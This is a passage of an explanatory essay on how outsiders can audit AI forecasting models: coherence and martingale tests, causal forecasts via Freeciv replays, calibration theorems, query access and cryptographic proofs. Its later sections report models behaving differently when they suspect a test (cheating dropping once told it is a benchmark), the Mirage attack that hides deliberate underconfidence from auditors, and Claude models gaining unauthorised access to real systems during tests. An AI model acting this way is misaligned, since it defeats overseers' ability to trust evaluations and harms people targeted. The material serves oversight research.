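Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 related events, all concerning a stock's next-day return, and put each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. An auditor should therefore ask the questions separately, as different users would.

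The test works just as well on distant events. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the next-day figure.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested models' answers to questions from forecasting platforms and news articles against ten consistency rules. A set of answers failed if it was at least as incoherent as giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed on 58% of claim-and-negation pairs from the platforms. More recent models reliably follow some of the simple rules. In *OptimismBench*'s English tests (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts.

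Models still have trouble with harder questions. *Latent Coherence* tested seven models on a rule that the Scientist AI design relies on: a model's direct answer must equal the average of its answers under each possible explanation, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a model reads reports about whether a textile plant will close, then estimates the chance that one newspaper is a careful source. If it estimates 26%, and the chance of closure is 11% if the newspaper is careful and 37% if it isn't, its direct answer should be about 30%. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the values required by the rule by less than 2 percentage points on average.

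GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had larger gaps, equal in average size. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the question's wording, so averaging over several wordings would reduce them. Gemini's gaps varied as much, but around values other than zero, and averaging would not remove these offsets.

How incoherent a model's probabilities are also depends on how the user gets them. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that the sum of Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 when read from the first token, but by 0.122 when the model wrote them out. For Jev, a model built to return probabilities directly, the difference was 0.064. Yet when Jev gave probabilities for three mutually exclusive options one at a time, they added up to 0.14 more than 1.

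### Does coherence predict accuracy?

Repairing incoherent probabilities can improve their Brier score whatever the outcome. If a model gives 60% to both a claim and its negation, its average score on the two is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26, whichever is true. Answering 50% to both would improve this to 0.25. The gain is certain but small, so repairs like this won't make a poor forecaster good.

Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rank correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.91, so the more coherent models were usually more accurate. Memorization may explain some of this correlation, because several models' training data extended past the test dates, and a model that had memorized the outcomes would be both coherent and accurate.

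Paleka and colleagues used only questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. They compared incoherence with Brier scores across forecasters built from up to eight models:

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Claim and negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
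| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined rules predicted accuracy only a little better than a general knowledge test did, which suggests that much of the link between following the rules and being accurate exists because stronger models do better in general. The conditional rule was much more informative than the negation rule. One possible reason is that a forecaster who always answers 50% satisfies the negation rule but breaks the conditional one, since 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5.

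Coherence can also help a user decide which of a model's answers to doubt. In *Latent Coherence*, direct answers with large gaps had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those with small gaps, depending on the model. Some of this difference is expected, because two very different answers to the same question can't both be close to the truth. But a user can't tell from the gap alone which answer to keep. When the gap was large, the answer built from parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

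### Predictable changes of mind

Probabilities that change over time should also be consistent. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might give tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a forecaster gives a merger a 60% chance, and a court ruling tomorrow is equally likely to raise this to 80% or lower it to 40%. The average is 60%, which matches today's forecast. If the bad ruling would lower it only to 50%, the average would be 65%, and the forecaster should say 65% today. A sequence of probabilities with this property is called a martingale. If an auditor can use information the model already has to predict that its probability will rise or fall on average, the model is making an error.

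He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models' probabilities drift as they reason. They fitted the equation

change in probability = M × starting probability + constant,

where M should be zero. A second model estimated the probabilities from the text. M was positive in 51 of 54 tests of step-by-step reasoning, with an average of 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on opinions that Reddit users had posted for debate. At 0.103, a claim that starts at 80% gains about 6 percentage points more per step than one that starts at 20%. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are old by 2026 standards. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites an earlier finding that language models also violated the martingale property in controlled tests with artificial data.

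He et al. call the drift belief entrenchment and found that larger values of M were associated with worse Brier scores on forecasting questions. But a positive M can also mean that the initial probabilities were too cautious. If a model starts at 60% on claims that are true 80% of the time, and at 40% on claims that are true 20% of the time, moving to 80% and 20% is an improvement. Predictable drift therefore shows that some of the probabilities are wrong, but outcomes are needed to determine which ones.

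*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that errors in measuring the probabilities also bias the test. If the measured starting probability is too high, the next measured change will be too low, which pushes M below zero. With true probabilities that vary by 20 percentage points and independent measurement errors of 5 points, a perfectly rational model would have an M of about −0.06. Random measurement errors are therefore unlikely to explain He and colleagues' positive results.

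The biochemistry study also uses a test that compares the squared changes in a probability with the fall in uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p). For a rational forecaster, the two are equal on average. In the merger example, the probability moves by 0.2 either way, which is a squared change of 0.04. Uncertainty starts at 0.24 and averages 0.20 after the ruling, so it also falls by 0.04. A forecaster who goes from 60% to 80% and back to 60% has squared changes totaling 0.08 with no fall in uncertainty, and doing this on many questions is a sign of overreaction. A model that never changes its probabilities passes both tests, however much evidence it ignores.

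### Changes that shouldn't matter

A probability shouldn't change when someone rewords the question, translates it or lists the options in a different order. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to their stock questions, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." This made GPT-OSS-120B's answers significantly less coherent. A note saying that the user's gut feeling was around 70% had one of the largest effects. If such a note pulls the probabilities of both an event and its opposite toward 70%, the two probabilities will add up to more than 1.

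A confidence score can be stable under rewording even if it doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 models. Confidence usually changed little when the instructions were reworded or when a model expressed the same answer differently, but it also changed little when the answer's meaning changed. In a simulation, the researchers gave every answer to the same question the same confidence, based only on how hard the question was. This method had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, although it would be as confident that Australia's capital is Sydney as that it is Canberra. Auditors should therefore test changes that ought to affect confidence as well as changes that shouldn't. The tests covered only English, and the rewordings were mild.

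*OptimismBench* repeated some of its checks in ten languages. One check used pairs of questions with different "doses" of the same cause, where the probabilities should follow a particular order. Gemini 3 Flash got the order wrong in 33% of pairs in English and 47% in Japanese. With only 72 pairs per language, some of that difference could be due to chance.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, while a causal forecast gives the probability of the first if somebody makes the second happen. *Latent Coherence* illustrates the difference with 500 batteries, some charged slowly and some quickly. Of the slowly charged batteries, 59.8% kept most of their capacity, compared with 32.1% of those charged quickly. But technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from a newer production line, which lasted longer regardless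 of charging speed.

To find the effect of charging, one has to calculate the rates separately for each line, then weight them by each line's share of all 500 batteries. If the technicians had charged every battery slowly, 52.6% would have kept most of their capacity:

0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 = 0.526.

The same calculation for fast charging gives 45.4%, so the real advantage of slow charging is about 7 percentage points instead of 28. The models nearly always answered such questions correctly when given the full table. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each once gave the conditional figure instead of the causal one.

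Policy questions don't come with a table of probabilities to check a forecast against. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause over a billion dollars in damage. It gave 62% if the United States passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing frontier AI training, and 8% otherwise. It explained that Congress would pass such a law so quickly only after a terrible shock, which might itself involve that damage. The two forecasts are coherent and may be sensible, but a politician could easily misread them as evidence that a pause causes disasters.

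FutureSearch now tells its forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to make the decision. It recommends this approach only when one person will decide soon, has provided the relevant background and can't easily reverse the choice. The company judges that the approach works as well as advice from a great human forecaster, but it bases this on the quality of its forecaster's reasoning, which is much weaker evidence than a comparison with causal outcomes.

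AI models have been weak even at ordinary conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models around November 2025, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions and seemed to misunderstand them. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions. The institute is preparing a new test.

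### Replaying a simulated world

A computer game, unlike history, can be replayed with one thing changed. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Computer players run the game to turn 60, and a forecaster then reads a report on the situation and predicts what will happen in later turns. To score causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, switch one civilization to a republic or give it 500 gold, and let the copy continue.

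In a pilot with Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the wording was conditional but nothing in the game had changed. It rose to 0.360 when there was a real switch to a republic, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Conditional wording alone therefore didn't cause the higher score. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations, and the tests are too small to establish how well models forecast causal effects.

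Replays also let us check a single probability. A November version of the project, *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), ran each of eight saved games 1,000 times from turn 60 to turn 210. If a civilization collapses in 300 of 1,000 replays, its chance of collapse from that saved game is about 30%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Comparing a forecast with this frequency isn't quite fair to the forecaster, who sees only a report and may reasonably be unsure about details in the saved game.

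The games can also produce rare disasters in large numbers. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses them to study forecasts when wars, conquests or changes of regime interrupt a trend. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis in which about half of the treasury values at the longest horizons fell below the model's 10th-percentile forecast.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to the real world. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between accuracy in Freeciv and accuracy on ForecastBench's real-world data questions was 0.43. The correlation with a general index of AI ability was 0.48, so general ability might explain the link. Both figures are for ordinary forecasts, not causal ones. Alexander argues that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting could be similar in both worlds even if the real one is harder to predict. That is possible, but the effects of a real law depend on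 how people respond to it, and Freeciv has fixed rules and computer players that don't adapt as people do. A model that confuses correlation with causation in Freeciv probably can't be trusted with policy questions, but one that avoids this mistake there could still get policy questions wrong.

### Passing the checks without knowing more

A coherent set of beliefs can be wrong throughout. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody can make a Dutch book against this forecaster, or against one who gives each of four ranges a 25% chance without looking at any data.

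This matters because developers can train models on the checks. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit as a training signal, but that signal alone would reward both of these forecasters. Paleka and colleagues tried a simpler method that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts, without training, to agree with its answers to related questions. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved. The researchers suggest having an adversary search for checks that a model will fail, which would make it harder for the model to pass by learning a fixed list of checks.

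They have also published 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028. Auditors can score models' coherence on these now and, once the outcomes are known, check whether the more coherent models were also more accurate.

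## What an outside party can verify, and with what access

An auditor can test a model's coherence using only its answers to a list of questions. Most other checks need more access, and no kind of access lets the auditor confirm everything.

| Access | What an outsider can confirm | What stays unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | Whether the reported figures fit together | Whether the company ran the tests as described, and which results it left out |
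| A log of past predictions | Calibration and Brier score on the logged cases, overall and within groups | Whether the log is complete, and how the model does on new kinds of question |
| Live queries | Coherence, results on fresh questions, and how a probability responds to changed evidence | Whether customers get the same model |
| Token probabilities | How likely each next token is, without the noise of repeated sampling | Why those tokens are likely |
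| Weights and activations | The output for any input, and the effect of editing the network's internal activity | Whether the model saw the test questions in training |
| Training records | Whether the training data contained the test questions, and what the developer rewarded | Whether the training had the intended effect |

An outside party can check some claims using only published scores. If a company reports 80% accuracy, an average confidence of 95% and an ECE of 0.05, at least one figure is wrong, because the ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which here is 0.15.

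Deeper access doesn't make the shallower kinds unnecessary. Someone with a forecasting model's weights still needs a dated log to know that its forecasts were made before the events.

### Calibrated without knowing anything

A log that shows good calibration is weaker evidence of a forecaster's knowledge than it looks. Forecaster A in the rainy town was perfectly calibrated but knew only the base rate. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, not even the base rate, can become calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days by choosing some forecasts at random.

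Forecasting can be treated as a game against an opponent called Nature, who picks the weather and may try to make the forecasts look bad. If the forecaster doesn't randomise, Nature can put every forecast on the wrong side by sending rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and a dry day otherwise. Randomising helps because, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Nature is usually assumed to see everything the forecaster does except the random draw.

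In a simplified version of the method, the forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and keeps a tally for each one. The tally is the number of rainy days so far on which that forecast was given, minus the number those forecasts implied. If the 30% forecasts have had two rainy days too many and the 40% forecasts two too few, the forecaster tosses a coin to decide which of the two to announce.

| Weather | Effect if the forecast was 30% | Effect if the forecast was 40% | Average change in total error |
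|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Error grows by 0.7 | Error shrinks by 0.6 | +0.05 |
| Dry | Error shrinks by 0.3 | Error grows by 0.4 | +0.05 |

Whether or not it rains, the total error grows by about 0.05 a day, which leaves a long-run calibration error of about 5 percentage points. A finer scale makes this error smaller. If some tally is exactly zero, the forecaster announces the forecast with that tally. Otherwise a neighbouring pair like this always exists, because days with a 0% forecast can't have had too little rain and days with a 100% forecast can't have had too much, so the tallies must switch from too much to too little somewhere in between.

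If it rains at random on 30% of days, this forecaster will end up forecasting close to 30%, and its Brier score will be no better than A's. The method guarantees calibration but not resolution. An operator can unintentionally produce a similar record by recalibrating a worthless confidence score every week against the latest results.

### Harder tests have the same weakness

An auditor cannot reliably detect an ignorant forecaster by designing a cleverer test of forecasts against outcomes. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows that such a forecaster can pass any pass-or-fail test based on forecasts and outcomes, whatever the outcomes are, as long as the test is one that a forecaster who states the true probabilities would pass.

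The argument treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and Nature, which picks the weather. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, even a random one, it could announce the true probabilities and pass. So for each strategy, some forecasting method passes. The minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, then implies that a single randomised method passes against every strategy. Shmaya later proved a similar result for a very broad mathematical class of tests.

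This method has limits in a real audit. The forecaster has to learn each result before making the next forecast, so the method can't be used if the auditor collects 500 forecasts before any of the questions resolve. It is also slow. The error usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T forecasts, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many forecasts, and Gupta and Ramdas prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. Finally, the method assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast's random draw. This assumption fails if the published forecast affects the outcome, as with the bank whose customers read it.

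Sandroni's theorem covers only tests that the truth always passes. It doesn't cover a test that demands a better Brier score than the base rate would get, because an honest forecaster of coin tosses would fail it. This is a good reason to compare forecasters with baselines and with each other rather than look at calibration alone. An auditor can also make assumptions about the events. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives a test that a false forecaster can't manipulate if the events are exchangeable, which conformal prediction also assumes.

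The last option is to ask for predictions beyond the forecasts actually made. According to *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008), there are tests that an ignorant forecaster can't pass, but they require these extra predictions, such as what the forecaster would say on Thursday if Wednesday turned out wet. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs such a test. A log of actual forecasts doesn't contain the extra predictions, but an auditor can get them by querying the model or from an explicit probability model.

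### The case for letting auditors ask questions

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, make a separate argument for query access. They imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board sees patients' files with the real outcomes, or the same kind of files with outcomes that a computer made up using the program's probabilities. If the program gave a patient 80%, the made-up outcome is survival 80% of the time. The program passes if no test A on an agreed list can tell the two apart by more than a small margin ε:

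|P(A accepts a real case) − P(A accepts a made-up case)| ≤ ε.

How demanding this is depends on what the board may look at:

1. The files and outcomes only.
2. The program's prediction for each patient in the files as well.
3. The program's answers about any patient the board cares to describe, including invented ones.
4. The program's code.

Passing at level 2 is roughly equivalent to multicalibration. For the first two levels, Dwork and colleagues show that if the tests have size s, a program of size proportional to s/ε² can always pass, however complicated the real causes of survival are. When the tests can query the program or read its code, programs that pass still exist, but the ones Dwork and colleagues construct can be enormous.

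Under certain assumptions, it can be proved that some prediction programs must be able to do calculations a board can't do in order to pass that board's checks. The proof uses a series of increasingly hard calculations, where a few answers to one calculation are enough to work out an answer to the next. Patients are divided into groups, and each group's outcomes depend on a harder calculation than the previous group's. A board that can't do the harder calculations itself can ask the program about an easier group and use the answers to check the next one. Each check takes little computation, but a program that passes all of them must be able to do the hardest calculation. The board couldn't run these checks with only a file of past predictions, because it needs to query the program.

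Dwork and colleagues prove two versions of this result, and AI systems' refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 affected them differently. The hypothesis says that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. The stronger version of the result assumes that counting k-cliques, groups of k people in a network who all know each other, takes time that grows like the size of the network raised to a power proportional to k. The hypothesis implies this assumption and was a main reason to believe it. A faster method for 3-SAT isn't known to give a faster way of counting cliques, so the assumption hasn't been refuted, but it has lost much of its support.

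The other version assumes only that BPP ≠ PSPACE. Roughly, this means that a computer can solve some problems with a reasonable amount of memory but not in a reasonable amount of time, even with random numbers. The new 3-SAT algorithms are faster than exponential time but slower than polynomial time, so they don't contradict this assumption. However, this version uses a less realistic example, in which the outcomes may take exponential time to generate and the board has to detect a much smaller margin.

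Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query the programs they audit. Practical tests, such as feeding in a false barometer reading or removing a news article, require query access regardless of what turns out to be true about cliques in complexity theory.

Even a program that passes every feasible test can be wrong about individual patients. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible calculation can tell them apart. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival will pass, and no feasible program can do better.

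### Proving when a forecast was made

A forecaster can keep a forecast secret and later prove that it was made before a certain date. The forecaster combines the question, the probability and a long random number into one text, runs it through a hash function (a public procedure that turns any text into a short code), and publishes the code with a trusted date. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from the code or find another text with the same code. Without the random number, a rival could find the probability by trying all 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100. After the deadline, the forecaster reveals the text, and anyone can recompute the code and compare it with the published one.

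This timestamped commitment shows that the forecast existed on that date and hasn't changed since. It doesn't show how many other commitments the forecaster made. Someone who commits separately to each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions can later reveal only the correct set. An auditor should therefore accept only one commitment per question from each registered forecaster, and count a forecast as failed if the forecaster never reveals it. The commitment also doesn't show which model made the forecast, or whether a person did.

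### Proving which model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that a statement about a secret, here the model's weights, is true without revealing the secret. The company commits to the weights, then proves that the committed model produces a particular output from a particular input. The company has only a negligible chance of convincing the auditor of a false statement. For a language model, the statement would also have to cover the random numbers the software used to pick each token.

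Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, apply such proofs to confidence that a company has lowered on purpose. They imagine a lender who wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to be unsure about those applicants, and the "uncertain" cases go to a long and discouraging review. Rabanser and colleagues call the attack Mirage. For the targeted group, training pulls the probability of the right answer toward

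ε + (1 − ε)/C,

where C is the number of possible answers. With two answers and ε = 0.2, this is 60%. The model still gets the answer right, so a test of accuracy finds nothing, but a lender who reviews every case below 70% will review this whole group.

A proof that the lender ran its model correctly would not expose the dishonest behaviour, because that behaviour is in the weights. In Rabanser and colleagues' protocol, the auditor instead supplies cases with known answers. The lender proves what confidence its committed model gives to each case, the protocol sorts the confidences into bins, and the auditor learns only whether the calibration error in every bin is below an agreed limit.

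| Task | Share of cases targeted | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Error in the targeted bin | Proof time per case | Data sent per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a loan be repaid? | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 | 0.42 s | 2.8 MB |
| Does someone earn over $50,000? | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.73 s | 4.8 MB |
| How old is the person in a photo? | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 | 333 s | 1.27 GB |

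In the loan example, the attack targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted to borrow for home improvements. The overall ECE afterwards was only 0.029, which most language model developers would consider very good. The error shows up clearly only in the bin the attack used, so an auditor who asked for a single calibration figure would probably miss it.

The time and data required are manageable for small models but prohibitive for large ones. A thousand loan cases take about seven minutes on a laptop. The researchers estimate that a thousand photographs would take nearly four days and 1.27 terabytes, using a network with roughly 25 million weights. A language model with 8 billion weights is about 300 times larger and runs once for every token.

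The method can only detect problems that the auditor's test cases cover. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted group from the test cases. Weaker attacks are also harder to detect, though they benefit the lender less. A high calibration error doesn't prove dishonesty, since many models are badly calibrated by accident. To be assured that the lender uses the committed model on real applicants, the auditor also needs proofs for those applicants' cases.

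These proofs certify only the calculation. If the explicit model uses the wetter town's prior, a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the program computes 89%, even though that figure is mistaken. It also wouldn't show that the variable named "barometer" contains a barometer reading.

### When the model suspects a test

An auditor's results are useful only if the model behaves in the test as it does in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In 96% of runs of one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

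The 96% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model has the same thought during ordinary work. If that is also 96% of the time, the thought doesn't distinguish tests from real tasks. If it is 5%, observing the thought multiplies the odds that the model is in a test by about 19. The model may also consider the possibility that it is in a test without believing it or acting on it.

There is some evidence that recent models act on the belief that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Opus 5.5, readings of the model's internal activity linked treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice. cheema fairly objects that Anthropic says little about which way those choices went or how much they changed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step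 Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice measured the direction in a small experiment, by adding one line to a task telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

To give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, a model has to be able to tell them apart, and detecting that it is being tested doesn't give it that ability. A good test result therefore shows that the model has the ability, at least on questions it hasn't memorised. It doesn't show whether the model uses the ability in ordinary work, where it might round every confidence up to 95% because users like confident answers.

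An auditor can look for such a difference by adding peralice's line to a random half of the questions and comparing the confidences. A match is only weak evidence that there is no difference, because the model may detect a test even without the line. A better check is to log confidences during ordinary use and score them once the answers are known. The auditor, not the company, should choose which logged cases to score.

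### What access outsiders get in practice

Most outsiders can use only published scores and whatever queries they can pay for, which often don't return token probabilities. Open-weight models allow fuller access, which is why so much research on confidence uses Llama and Qwen rather than the models most people talk to.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, obtain access to the models for evaluation and require corrective measures. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

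The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, specifies what access the Commission may request: access through an API (the interface programmers use to send queries), internal access, source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission may also inspect and change the system's state during an interaction, which an auditor needs to do to edit activations. The access can include everything that the company's own employees have. The list doesn't mention training records, but it isn't exhaustive, and the Commission can request documents separately.

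Because a company might recognise an evaluation, the regulation also lets the Commission make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This stops the company from studying the questions, but it doesn't stop the model from recognising them. When appointing outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, staff or funding with a provider, and whether they had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months.

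The Commission can use these powers to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks, according to its summary of *Article 92*. The implementing regulation sets no standard for calibration, and a hospital or bank can't use it to find out whether answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The law's definition of a general-purpose model, as published by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A pre-release model like the one AISI tested may therefore fall outside these powers.

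Companies also give outside evaluators access by agreement, but what the evaluators can verify depends on whether the logs they receive are complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Later, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. No outside team could read that many, and an evaluator who had received only the original 141,000 would have had no way of knowing that others were missing.
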